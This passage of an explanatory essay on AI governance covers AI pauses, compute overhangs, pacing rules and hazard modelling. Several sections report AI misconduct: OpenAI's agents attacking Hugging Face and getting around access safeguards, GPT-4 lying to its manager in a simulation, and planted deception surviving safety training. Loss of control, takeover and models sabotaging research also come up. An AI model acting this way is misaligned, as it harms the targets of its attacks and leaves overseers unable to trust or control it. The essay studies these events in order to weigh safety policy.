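- **Remedy:** hospitals keep offline copies of their records, practise working on paper and agree in advance where to send urgent patients.

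Suppose criminals attempt 1,000 attacks on hospitals a year, one in ten succeeds and each success costs $5 million, for a total of $500 million. If protective measures cut the number of attempts, the success rate and the cost of each success by 30 per cent each, there are 700 attempts, 49 successes and about $172 million of damage, almost two thirds less. But if cheaper AI then triples the number of attempts, the damage rises to about $515 million, slightly more than at the start. Hospitals would have to keep improving their protection to prevent losses from growing.

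Restrictions can give institutions time to prepare. If companies keep their best hacking models away from criminals for two years, hospitals have two years to repair their systems. But a hospital that makes no repairs in that time will be just as vulnerable when criminals get the same abilities elsewhere.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more sceptical of restricting access. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that governments can't keep powerful AI in a few hands for long, because the knowledge is widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. They also argue that trying would concentrate power in a few companies and leave society dependent on them, so that one failure could affect everyone. They prefer resilience, meaning many separate defences that limit harm even when some fail.

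They add that a model often lacks the information to identify a harmful request. A persuasive email to an employee might be marketing or the start of a fraud, and the model that writes it has access only to the text. The company that receives it can check the sender, scan the links and limit what one deceived employee can do. Defences therefore often work better at the company than inside the model.

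The events of July 2026 support them in part. Hugging Face stopped the attack by itself, and the safeguards on American models only hindered its analysis. The agents came from one of the few companies that would have had access under any restrictive policy, so limits on who may have AI would not have prevented the attack, but neither would wider access. The Australian government didn't detect the break-in at its Medicare site by itself, so resilience is uneven even among well-funded institutions.

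How much wider access to AI helps defenders also depends on the danger. A software company can send a repair to millions of computers within days. IFP warns that in some fields attackers may have a lasting advantage because nobody can develop defences in time. A new virus might be an example. Laboratories can design a vaccine quickly, but they still have to test it, manufacture it and get it to billions of people. Wider access to AI helps defenders much less when manufacturing is what holds them up. The case for restricting access is stronger for such dangers.

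### The school bans

Schools have to adapt to AI without knowing much about its effects. In September 2026, the two largest American school districts announced bans on students' use of generative AI, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026). New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles's moratorium covers all students.

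Two months later, Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (2026) reported on a Stanford review of 1,686 papers, only 52 of which (about 3 per cent) could test cause and effect. In those studies, students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently.

The districts acted on little evidence, but so did the schools that had brought chatbots into lessons. A ban can also be the cautious choice, because a district can lift it quickly, whereas schools may be unable to give up chatbots they have come to depend on, as Acemoglu and Lensman warned. New York blocked ChatGPT on school devices and networks in January 2023 and lifted that earlier ban four months later.

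The episode also shows how time can be wasted. More than three years after that first ban, researchers still had only a few dozen good studies. A blanket ban will produce little more evidence, because it leaves no comparable classes that use AI, and students can still use AI for homework.

The district would do better to make the ban part of an experiment. It could randomly choose which willing schools may use AI for explanations and practice, keep AI out of the others for a year, and then give every student the same test without AI. The district would learn whether the distinction in the Stanford review holds in its own classrooms and whether teachers can enforce it, since a chatbot that explains an essay question can also write the essay. Younger children could stay out of the trial until there were results for older ones. The trial would cost more than announcing a ban, but that cost is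 small compared with the harm a wrong policy could do to hundreds of thousands of students.

### Where preparation falls short

Preparation can become an excuse for delay, because there is always more to learn and a politician who opposes any rule can call for another study. Winter and Bullock say that binding rules may become necessary once transformative AI is close and grave dangers are appearing, but people could argue for years about whether that has happened. They also note that hardly anyone publicly opposes more government testing of AI, yet bills to establish it have had no serious chance of passing. The American record is worse than this objection suggests, because the government has put off much of the preparation as well as the restrictions.

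One remedy is to decide in advance when limits will take effect. Winter and Bullock mention "if-then commitments", rules that take effect only when a specified event occurs. For example, Congress could pass a law requiring companies to get approval before releasing a model once independent testers find that models can carry out a major cyberattack unaided. The requirement would then take effect without another vote, unless opponents won one to stop it. Choosing the event is difficult. A badly chosen test could trigger the rule for a harmless model or miss a dangerous one, so an agency would need to be able to revise the test.

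Another objection is that information changes little unless someone has the power to act on it. Basu mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. More such warnings would not have helped if they had gone to the same executives.

Disclosure can still work through customers, investors and courts, as when California used OpenAI's own statements in its lawsuit. But later research undermined a famous example of its success. Los Angeles County began grading restaurants on hygiene in 1998, with the grades displayed at the door, and in 2003 the economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie estimated that this had reduced hospital admissions for food poisoning by 20 per cent. In 2019 Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader found the same fall in nearby counties that had not changed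 their grading. A large salmonella outbreak had hit the whole region before grading began, so admissions would have fallen anyway. Diners can at least understand a hygiene grade and eat elsewhere, but few people can judge an AI company's safety plan, and those harmed when a cyberattack cuts a hospital's power may not be the company's customers.

Adaptation also does little against an irreversible loss of control. Hospitals can restore their records after an attack, but any remedy requires people to still be in charge. Bernardi and colleagues apply their framework to a gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers, where it could help if people notice in time to take decisions back, but it can't help after a sudden loss. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a sudden loss is likely, and they trust ordinary safeguards such as limited access rights, audits and fail-safes. OpenAI's agents got around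 several such safeguards in 2026. People could still stop the agents, so the incidents don't prove that a catastrophe is coming, but they are a reason not to rely on these safeguards alone.

Radical optionality is weakest on emergency powers. Winter and Bullock want agencies to have flexible powers, but they deliberately leave out broader emergency powers because a government could abuse them. They point to the Department of War, which appeared to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation. Their fear is justified, but a government that followed their advice could discover that a company was about to lose control of a model and have no legal power to intervene. If legal powers take years to design, as they say, the government would not have time to create them.

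A narrow standby power would reduce both dangers. Congress could let a regulator halt the training or internal use of a model for 30 days, but only for a few named risks and only on evidence from independent testers. A court would have to approve any extension. Because the power would already exist, the regulator could act once it had the evidence, without waiting for a new law.

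## The argument that an early pause makes later danger worse

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, campaigners asked for a much broader halt than a 30-day order against one model. In *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the Future of Life Institute (2023) called on all AI developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if developers didn't agree quickly. More than 30,000 people signed the open letter, including Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio.

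The signatories wanted developers to use the time to write shared safety rules with outside experts. They also wanted politicians to use it to set up AI regulators, track large stocks of compute and make companies liable for harm. Work on GPT-4 and weaker models could continue.

No company paused. A year later, Aguirre (2024) wrote in the institute's *The Pause Letter* that companies had, if anything, sped up. Musk announced his own AI company less than four months after signing. Governments did more. Aguirre lists President Biden's executive order on AI, the first global AI safety summit and the European Union's AI Act. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) credits the letter with making it normal to voice deep fears about AI. But the EU had proposed its law in 2021, and ChatGPT had alarmed politicians before the letter, so it's hard to tell how much the letter achieved.

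A six-month pause might hardly have affected OpenAI, the leading company. Sam Altman said in April 2023 that it wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't be for some time. Later that year, Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a debate about pausing AI. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, the organisers couldn't find anyone to defend the simple six-month version, although many participants had signed the letter calling for it. The participants instead debated longer pauses, better-timed pauses and pauses that would end once a regulator was ready. An objection to one of these may not apply to the others.

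### How a pause could lead to a jump

Nora Belrose's *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) was the most discussed essay in that debate. Belrose, an AI researcher, argues that chips would keep getting faster for the same price while companies were forbidden to train larger models on them. This would create an overhang, unused potential that allows a sudden jump in capability when a restriction ends. A jump is more dangerous than steady progress because people have less time to study each model and correct its faults before a stronger one arrives. Safety researchers would also make little progress during the pause because they need current models to study.

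The last premise rests partly on history. Before 2020, researchers had nothing resembling a general-purpose AI to experiment on, and Belrose thinks the theories they produced were mostly wrong and misled later researchers. Other participants replied that some of the early theory has held up. A pause in 2023 also wouldn't have recreated those conditions, because researchers would still have had GPT-4.

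Many of the people who fear AI most accept that sudden jumps in AI capability are dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, think people may get only one chance to make a sufficiently powerful AI safe. The disagreement is mainly about whether a pause would cause a jump, and how large the jump would be.

### What a one-year pause would release

Suppose the compute available for the largest training run quadruples every year, doubling every six months. Call the largest run at the start of the pause 1. For the next twelve months, no company may train anything larger. The table shows the largest run a company could start at each date in four cases:

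- **No pause:** companies use all the compute they have.
- **Sudden end:** compute grows as usual during the pause, and the limit disappears after a year.
- **Slower chips:** the limit also disappears after a year, but compute only doubles during that year because companies buy fewer chips. It then grows at the old rate.
- **Gradual end:** compute grows as usual, but the regulator raises the limit to 2 after a year and doubles it every three months until it no longer matters.

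| Months since the pause began | No pause | Sudden end | Slower chips | Gradual end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 15 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 18 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| 24 | 16 | 16 | 8 | 16 |

On the day a pause ends suddenly, a company can start a training run four times as large as any before it, but this is no larger than the run it could have started that day without the pause. The pause does harm only because nobody has had six months to study a model trained at twice the pre-pause scale. But society has also had an extra year to prepare before anything stronger than the pre-pause models appears.

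If chip purchases slow, the jump shrinks to a doubling, the usual step, and each later model arrives six months late. Ending the pause gradually also avoids any step larger than a doubling, but the steps come every three months, so researchers get half the usual time with each model. The regulator could restore the usual time by doubling the limit only every six months, but a company that broke the rules could still use the spare chips to jump ahead immediately.

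Better methods would add to the overhang. If research on methods continued and each year tripled what developers could achieve with the same chips, the fourfold jump would become twelvefold. But researchers often need large training runs to find out which methods work at scale, so a pause would probably delay some of that progress.

Estimates of how much a longer pause would increase the size of the next training run vary widely. In the comments on *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, an essay that defends pausing, one critic calculates that three years of better chips would make a run 64 times as large for the same money. Equal progress in methods would raise this to 4,096 times, and growing budgets would raise it to about 32,000. The first figure assumes that Nvidia releases three new generations of graphics chips in three years, each four times as good as the last. Nvidia has released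 them about two years apart, so one or two generations would be more realistic, for a gain of 4 to 16 times. Belrose uses a much lower rate, with chip performance for the money doubling every two and a half years, which would make it 2.3 times as high after three years.

At that rate, chips improve by about a third in one year, so most of the fourfold growth in the example must come from companies buying more chips. They might buy fewer if they couldn't use them for larger models. This is the main reply in *Against “argument from overhang risk”*. A pause would also reduce investment in research and discourage people from entering the field, which would further slow progress after the pause ended.

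Critics answer that developers would still need chips to run their existing models, and that a realistic pause would cover only the largest training runs. This answer has become stronger since 2023 because many more people now pay to use AI, so a pause on training today would still leave a large market for chips.

Even a large overhang takes time to use, because companies have to build data centres, connect them to power and fix faults in larger training runs. The essay points out that researchers lose time with advanced models only if companies catch up faster than they would have progressed without a pause. If getting from today's models to dangerous ones would normally take two years, companies would have to catch up in months. Belrose's view of AI progress also makes a short pause less alarming. She expects sharply diminishing returns from compute, so a fourfold increase should bring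 only a moderate gain. By comparison, GPT-4 is thought to have needed more than 60 times as much compute as GPT-3.

### Overhangs in other technologies

If pauses usually cause jumps, the history of technology should contain examples. For AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger checked several hundred graphs from a database of 135 technologies and from 21 case studies of sudden progress. He looked for cases where something outside the technology, such as a war or a law, stopped progress while an important input kept improving, and where progress then caught up.

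The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work. Meanwhile, engineers developed jet engines for aircraft, and in 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time. Speeds then rose very quickly for two years, though they didn't quite return to the old trend.

Progress in optical cables paused and then caught up in a way that looked even more like an overhang on a graph, but the cause was internal, since engineers had to make three changes work together before they could build the next generation. Heninger also considered alcohol, which the United States banned from 1920 to 1933. He couldn't find comparable production costs, but people drank less after the ban than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

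He suggests several reasons why overhangs are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. Investors and talented staff leave a field when they think it has no future, and suppliers invest less after losing a major customer. The last problem did not affect jet engines because racing cars were a negligible part of their market.

The land speed record suggests that an overhang is likely only if someone else keeps paying for the input during the pause. A ban on large training runs would partly meet this condition, because companies would still buy chips to run existing models. According to a comment on the AI Impacts article, most technologies are limited by the pace of research into the technology itself, whereas AI may be limited by compute, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause.

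Heninger's search is good evidence that jumps don't follow automatically from pauses. It can't show that jumps are unlikely for AI, because few of the graphs seem to involve a pause that was imposed from outside and later ended. If half of all such pauses led to a jump, a researcher who found only three would still have a one in eight chance of seeing no jump. Heninger still considers an AI overhang plausible, but not the most likely outcome.

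Readers discussing *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* proposed another example, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the great powers' warships. One reader calculated that American aircraft carrier strength grew more than eightfold during the Second World War. Heninger looked into it and concluded that the available data on navies was too unreliable to use. The treaty also expired in 1936, years before most of the new carriers entered service, so the war explains the growth much better.

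### Pauses that never end

Matthew Barnett, another participant in the 2023 debate, worried about a pause that nobody would lift. He estimated a 10 to 50 per cent chance that society would delay advanced AI by more than ten years through restrictions with no fixed end. Developers might never be able to prove that a model wasn't hiding its intentions, so a government that demanded proof of safety could extend a six-month pause indefinitely. Germany's nuclear phase-out after Fukushima began with a three-month moratorium.

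Barnett's other examples are mixed. Scientists ended their 1974 moratorium on certain genetic experiments within about a year. He counts the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests among those that became permanent, because a treaty banned most tests in 1963. But the moratorium had collapsed in 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing. The nuclear powers then carried out 178 tests in 1962, compared with 116 in 1958. These counts show that activity can surge after a pause if governments keep preparing for its end, though they don't measure how good the weapons were.

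Barnett's second concern is enforcement. He cites estimates that the price of computing halves every two to three years, and that better methods for image recognition have halved the compute needed for a given result about every nine months. If both trends applied to a model that costs $100 million to train, the same model would cost about $250,000 after five years and $600 after ten. Even if a pause halved the rate at which methods improved, the cost after ten years would be about $60,000. Enforcing a short pause therefore requires inspectors at a few companies, but enforcing a very long one might require governments to monitor ordinary computers worldwide, which Barnett fears would require a global police state.

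Astral Codex Ten argues that the fear of a treaty leading to tyranny is misplaced, because treaties usually fail by never being signed or by not working. Voters who support limits on AI companies would turn against them once the limits affected their own laptops. The policy researcher David Manheim added that treaties often do some good without leading to tyranny, as with the ban on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

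These replies make oppression seem less likely, but they suggest that a long pause would eventually break down. A critic interviewed in *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* (2026) expects widespread cheating within three or four years, partly because AI is useful even in secret. A nuclear weapon, by contrast, deters other countries only if they know about it.

Opponents of a pause can't expect the full harm of both a permanent pause and a released overhang, because the overhang is released only if the pause ends. They can argue that a long pause forces a choice between the two, since governments would become more afraid to lift it as the overhang grew. That is a serious objection to an indefinite pause but a much weaker one to a short pause. Barnett said he was quite uncertain whether a brief pause would do more harm than good.

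### The pause that politics would deliver

Even a well-designed pause has to get through a legislature. On 25 March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to stop construction of AI data centres. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Sanders's Senate office calls the moratorium "a reasonable pause" to ensure the safety of humanity. The bill would cover data centres that draw more than 20 megawatts at peak, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*.

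Anton Leicht argues in *Press Play To Continue* (2026) that people who fear an AI catastrophe should oppose bills to pause AI. To pass, a pause would need support from people who worry about jobs, the environment or the power of technology companies. These groups have more political influence than those focused on catastrophe. In a compromise, the bill's supporters would therefore tend to give up the parts that matter most for safety, such as limits on what companies do with unreleased models.

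Leicht also expects politicians to pass a national pause before the next election and leave the much harder work of a treaty until later. Chips, money and researchers would then move abroad, and democracies would lose their influence over the technology. He thinks this would be worse than no pause.

A failed moratorium in Maine partly supports him. Brookings reports that the state's legislature voted to block permits for data centres until November 2027, but the governor vetoed the measure because it made no exception for one popular local project. The veto was about local interests and had little to do with the dangers of advanced AI. *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI* supports Sanders's concern about losing control of AI, but warns that his bill would barely slow AI and could make people associate AI safety with weak environmental arguments.

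Some supporters of a pause reply that national security officials would block a one-sided halt or turn it into international negotiations. This requires officials powerful enough to delay a popular law but who don't want to defeat it, which is possible but a demanding assumption. Other supporters would accept a flawed moratorium because it would at least slow the growth of compute.

They have a point about the overhang. A ban on large training runs lets unused chips pile up, whereas a ban on new data centres limits where companies can put them. A worldwide data-centre ban would look more like the "slower chips" case in the table, but if the ban applied only in the United States, companies could build elsewhere, as Leicht fears.

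Leicht's political forecast has held up less well. In March he saw no moderate politicians offering a milder version of a pause. By December there was the SAFE AI Act, which has a Republican backer and would let a regulator limit how fast capabilities grow. The Hugging Face attack probably did more than the pause campaign to bring this about, but the bill shows how quickly what is politically possible can change.

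### Whether 2023 was too early

In September 2026, Amodei called for the industry to slow down, but he still thinks a pause "made little sense" in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that nobody had a good answer for what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently as agents and weren't capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. He compares studying them for signs of later dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By contrast, researchers can learn a great deal from today's models about how AI goes wrong.

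Amodei is probably right that a year of research is worth more now, but he understates what researchers could learn then. In November 2023, the British safety group Apollo Research reported that GPT-4, playing a stock trader in a simulation, had acted on an inside tip and lied to its manager about it. In January 2024, Anthropic researchers published experiments in which deception they had planted in models survived standard safety training. Neither study used a model stronger than GPT-4. Amodei also had a commercial interest in the question, since a pause would have stopped his company from training larger models.

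Critics sometimes make a simpler argument from hindsight. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) notes that, three years after the letter, humans are still around and American unemployment is only 4.3 per cent. This counts against anyone who predicted disaster by 2026, but the letter set no such date, and its main concern was models that didn't yet exist.

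The better case for an early pause concerns institutions. Amodei says that more time for public debate about AI is "surely a good thing", and this was as true in 2023 as it is now. A pause could also have given companies and governments practice. They would have had to agree on which training runs counted, who could inspect them and what would allow work to resume. Mistakes would have done less damage then, because there were fewer large projects and less money at stake. When OpenAI paused some of its training in July 2026, its competitors still had no agreed way to join in. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism only the month before.

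But six months would not have been enough to build all this. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) accepts that its proposals would take longer, and says the pause could help "channel the political will" to carry them out. The pause might also have wasted that will, because if six months had passed without any visible benefit, politicians could have remembered it as an overreaction and refused a later one. And much of the preparation didn't require a pause. Britain set up its AI testing institute while companies kept training models, and the United States could have done more work of this kind.

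The institute's own precedent is the 1974 halt to genetic experiments. Scientists stopped the work they considered most dangerous and met at Asilomar in California the following February to agree on how to resume it safely. The US National Institutes of Health issued detailed rules in 1976. The short pause produced lasting institutions, and the research went ahead. But the agency paid for much of the work and could withdraw funding from a laboratory that broke the rules, whereas AI companies in 2023 got their money from investors who wanted them to move faster.

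## Slowing AI once it automates its own research

In July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Eventually 1,386 of them signed it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing, which means deliberately slowing gains in frontier capability without stopping all development.

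The letter's signatories didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, which helps explain the support. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, points out that people could sign whether or not they thought a slowdown was already justified. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. By an early count, only about 10 per cent of Anthropic's employees, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's had signed, but the signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist.

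Nate Soares thought the letter was far too soft, partly because it suggests that better security and oversight could contain a self-improving AI. Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, signed it but warned that pacing would work only if done internationally and that "a bad implementation can make things worse."

### What had changed since 2023

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, but he wants to slow down now for two reasons. AI progress has sped up drastically since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI helps to build its successors. The attack on Hugging Face also showed him what a group of badly aligned agents would do. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet's computing equipment and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

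Extra time has also become more useful. Mowshowitz quotes a commenter who used to think slowing down was pointless because a year's pause at the level of GPT-2, a model from 2019, would have changed nothing. The commenter then saw how much AI agents had sped up the best researchers in alignment, the work of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend, and concluded that six more months "might decide how this goes." According to Axios, even Sam Altman, a leading advocate of fast progress, said on a podcast after the attack that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development."

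### Amodei's proposals

In September, Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same access its employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Governments would help with this, because some of the coordination raises legal problems. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. He thinks an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

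*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned this into the outline of a law in November. The law would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Amodei still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

The speed limit is the most specific part. AI companies have used AI in small ways to improve AI for years, for example to write code that filters training data. At the other extreme, a model might build its successor, and that model the next, without human involvement or understanding. To draw a line between the two, Amodei suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days in which a company may not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. An agency could extend the period.

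Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, which could grow over time, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). It has also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). And it has delayed the start of its next model's main training run by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Amodei saying that no safety incident prompted the delay.

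Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait per model generation absurdly short. He calculates that if AI passes beyond human control after six more generations, the waits would delay that point by 84 days in total.

Even that is generous, as Häggström partly acknowledges, because it assumes that research stops during each wait. Anthropic's rule restricts only the new model, so staff can keep using the old one. Suppose each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the last one did. In 14 days with the old model, the company would do as much research as in about nine days with the new one, so each wait would delay it by only about five days. Six waits would delay it by about four weeks in total, less than Anthropic's single delay to its next training run. With 90-day waits, the total would be about six months.

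A waiting period also lets people examine a model before it can influence its successor. But two weeks is very little time for this. METR needed 11 weeks just to estimate how fast Anthropic's models were improving.

### Four ways to slow a company down

After the employees' letter, the AI Futures Project, a research group known for its detailed scenarios of AI progress, drafted more ambitious rules in about a week. Its *How to pace the US frontier* presents four tentative options. The group would begin with a pause, the simplest option, and work towards a cap on risk, which it thinks would be best if done well. In between, the government would choose either minimum compute shares or a rule about older models.

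| Option | Example | What inspectors must measure | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All compute serves outside customers | Whether any compute trains or improves models | Companies stockpile training data beforehand |
| Minimum compute shares | 70% for customers, 25% for published safety research | How companies use their chips, and how fast capabilities grow | Companies pass off capability research as something else |
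| Older models for AI research | Only models at least nine months old | Which models do AI research | Inspectors can't agree on what counts as AI research |
| Cap on assessed risk | Each company may run a 1% risk of existential catastrophe a month | The danger itself | Assessors make mistakes or give in to pressure |

A pause needs little preparation, because inspectors only have to confirm that every chip is either serving customers or idle. The AI Futures Project treats it as a stopgap, because human researchers could still find cheaper ways to run existing models, and a company that expected the pause could generate data for its next training run in advance.

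In the example, minimum compute shares would leave 5 per cent for capability research. A company could evade them by having a customer generate training data with its model and then buying the data, so the group would ban both such purchases and training on customers' data. Safety research is harder to police because most projects improve both safety and capability. The group would therefore make companies publish the results and most of the code. A company would then gain little by disguising capability work as safety work, since its rivals could read the work. But it might keep its best methods out of its safety research to avoid revealing them, which would make that research less useful. The group suggests starting with a share of about 5 per cent while regulators work out what companies must publish.

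Amodei's waiting period is a short version of the rule about older models. With a nine-month lag, the rule would slow companies most when AI was improving fastest, so people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself would have less reason to object. The rule would also delay the point at which a model could sabotage research or train its successor to serve its own goals. To enforce the rule, inspectors would have to examine a model's work and decide whether it was AI research. Exceptions for safety research would make this harder.

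A cap on assessed risk is the only one of these rules that limits danger directly. Independent assessors would estimate the danger over a coming period, and the regulator would average their estimates. A company could keep advancing if it used safer designs or better monitoring, and would have to stop using a model that misbehaved. But nobody can check such an estimate against a record of past catastrophes, companies would press for low numbers, and a government could use a high one to punish a company it disliked. Compute shares give officials less room for favouritism because the same share applies to every company.

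The example cap is also very loose. It allows each company a 1 per cent chance per month of something that might end in human extinction, while American aviation rules allow a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. In the AI Futures Project's example, regulation cuts the total risk to about 40 per cent, shared among three companies, without letting China take the lead. The group adds that even 1 per cent a month might be extremely hard to achieve when AI is changing so fast.

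### Danger per month and danger per step

The models that make safety research more productive are also more dangerous, so spending extra time with them adds risk. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) weighs the two effects using a mathematical model in which catastrophe means an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

Gan measures danger as a hazard, the chance per month of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. Hazards add up over time, and a total hazard of *H* gives a probability of 1 − e^(−*H*). A hazard of 1 per cent a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which gives a probability of about 11 per cent. The probability is slightly less than 12 per cent because the catastrophe can happen only once.

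The hazard has two sources. State hazard comes from running a model of a given capability, and it accumulates over time because the model has more chances to do harm. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose behaviour nobody knows yet, and it depends on how far capability advances, not how fast. Slowing down spreads the same steps over more months, so it adds state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged.

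Suppose a company plans ten advances in capability. Each advance adds 0.02 to the total hazard, and each month of running the company's models adds 0.01.

| Plan | Hazard from months | Hazard from steps | Total | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten months | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 26% |
| Twenty months, useless safety research | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 33% |
| Twenty months, safety research halves both hazards | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 18% |

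Slowing down helps only if someone uses the time to make the models safer. In Gan's main scenario, if safety research achieves nothing, minimum compute shares raise the chance of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points. A rule about older models raises it by about 17 points, because it adds most of its delay near the end, when the models are most dangerous.

This complicates the AI Futures Project's view that companies should slow down most in the late stages, when stronger AI can help with safety research. Gan compared the rules under ten assumptions about how safety research works. Minimum compute shares lowered the chance of catastrophe under all ten, by 15 to 71 points. The cap on risk, which delays development late, had effects ranging from a 74-point decrease to a 24-point increase. Delaying late worked well when safety research became much more productive as AI improved, or when the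 danger continued beyond the period the model covers.

A year's pause at the start lowers the danger by about 5 points even if safety research is useless, because compute accumulates during the pause and the company later gets through the most dangerous levels faster. But Gan assumes that a step is no more dangerous when a company takes it quickly, while people who worry about an overhang believe that it is.

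### What a limit on danger would require

Gan's scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering. At full speed, a company then takes 18 months to build AI that beats top experts at almost everything, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe on the way. The government promises that the total hazard from three companies will never exceed about 0.049 a month, and that no advance will come more than 12 months late, since a foreign rival might catch up by then. Development can therefore last at most 30 months.

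The amount of safety research needed follows in three steps:

1. Without any safety research, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, enough to cause a catastrophe after about 11 days on average. That is about 57 times the limit, so safety knowledge must cut it 57-fold.
2. Halving a hazard about 5.8 times cuts it 57-fold.
3. If a company devoted all its compute to safety research, each halving would take about 2.9 months. All of them together would take at least 17 months.

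The minimum of 17 months for safety research fits within the 30 months, but the company also has to build the models in that time. If safety research were half as productive as Gan assumes, the minimum would be 34 months. No rule could then satisfy both promises, so the government would have to accept more danger or more delay.

Gan proposes that the company spend the first year entirely on safety research and then follow its original development path a year late. This works because compute doubles every six months. Suppose the company starts with 100 units of compute and would normally use 50 of them for capability research. A year later it has 400 units, so the same 50 are an eighth of the total instead of half. The other seven eighths can go to safety research for the rest of the development period.

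This policy fulfils both promises as long as safety research is at least 69 per cent as productive as Gan assumes. At that minimum, the chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent, compared with 75 per cent at full speed in the main scenario. Customers lose 13 per cent of the value of AI services over five years, but they lose all of it for the first two and a half, because the company serves nobody until development ends. Few companies could survive that without public money. If the government could be sure that safety research was as productive as Gan assumes, customers would lose 4 per cent of the value over five years under a milder version, which would also leave an 8 per cent risk.

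The inputs to these results are judgements, not measurements, so none of the results is a forecast. The AI Futures Project offered the 75 per cent figure "for the sake of example", along with a guess that careful regulation could reduce it to 40 per cent. Gan treats that regulation as a one-year pause and works out how productive safety research must be for the pause to have this effect. The scenario therefore assumes that a year of safety research prevents a great deal of danger, which nobody has measured. Other estimates of the danger are much lower. Gan cites a forecasting group that puts the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25 per cent, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 per cent.

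The arithmetic still shows what a regulator would need to know. It also shows that a monthly limit alone can allow a high total risk. If the hazard stayed at Gan's limit for all 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 77 per cent, slightly higher than at full speed. The simulated risk is low only because the hazard is usually far below the limit. A government that adopted a monthly cap should therefore limit the total risk as well.

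### When to start

The AI Futures Project is confident that companies should slow down sharply once AI can fully automate software engineering. Its members' median forecasts for when that will happen run from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether an aggressive slowdown would do good now, but they all want to try a moderate one now. A government that waited for the milestone might still be debating whether AI had reached it long after it had.

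Gan's model can test the argument that safety research is worth more later. The table shows how long after the scenario starts it is best to begin a one-year pause devoted largely to safety research, and the chance of catastrophe that remains.

| How productive safety research is by the end | Early knowledge that still works at the end | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk if it starts in the best month |
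|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times as productive | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Same as at the start | Half | 2 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as productive | Half | 9 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting helps noticeably only if both stronger models make research more productive and findings from weaker models go out of date. Even then, starting at once is only three points worse than waiting. Waiting too long is a much bigger mistake. At full speed, three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. From about month 17, a pause of this kind does more harm than good, because the company is already running a very dangerous model and has little development left to make safer.

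The scenario starts with AI that can already do all of a company's programming, so it doesn't show that a pause in 2023 would have been wise.

### The lives lost to delay

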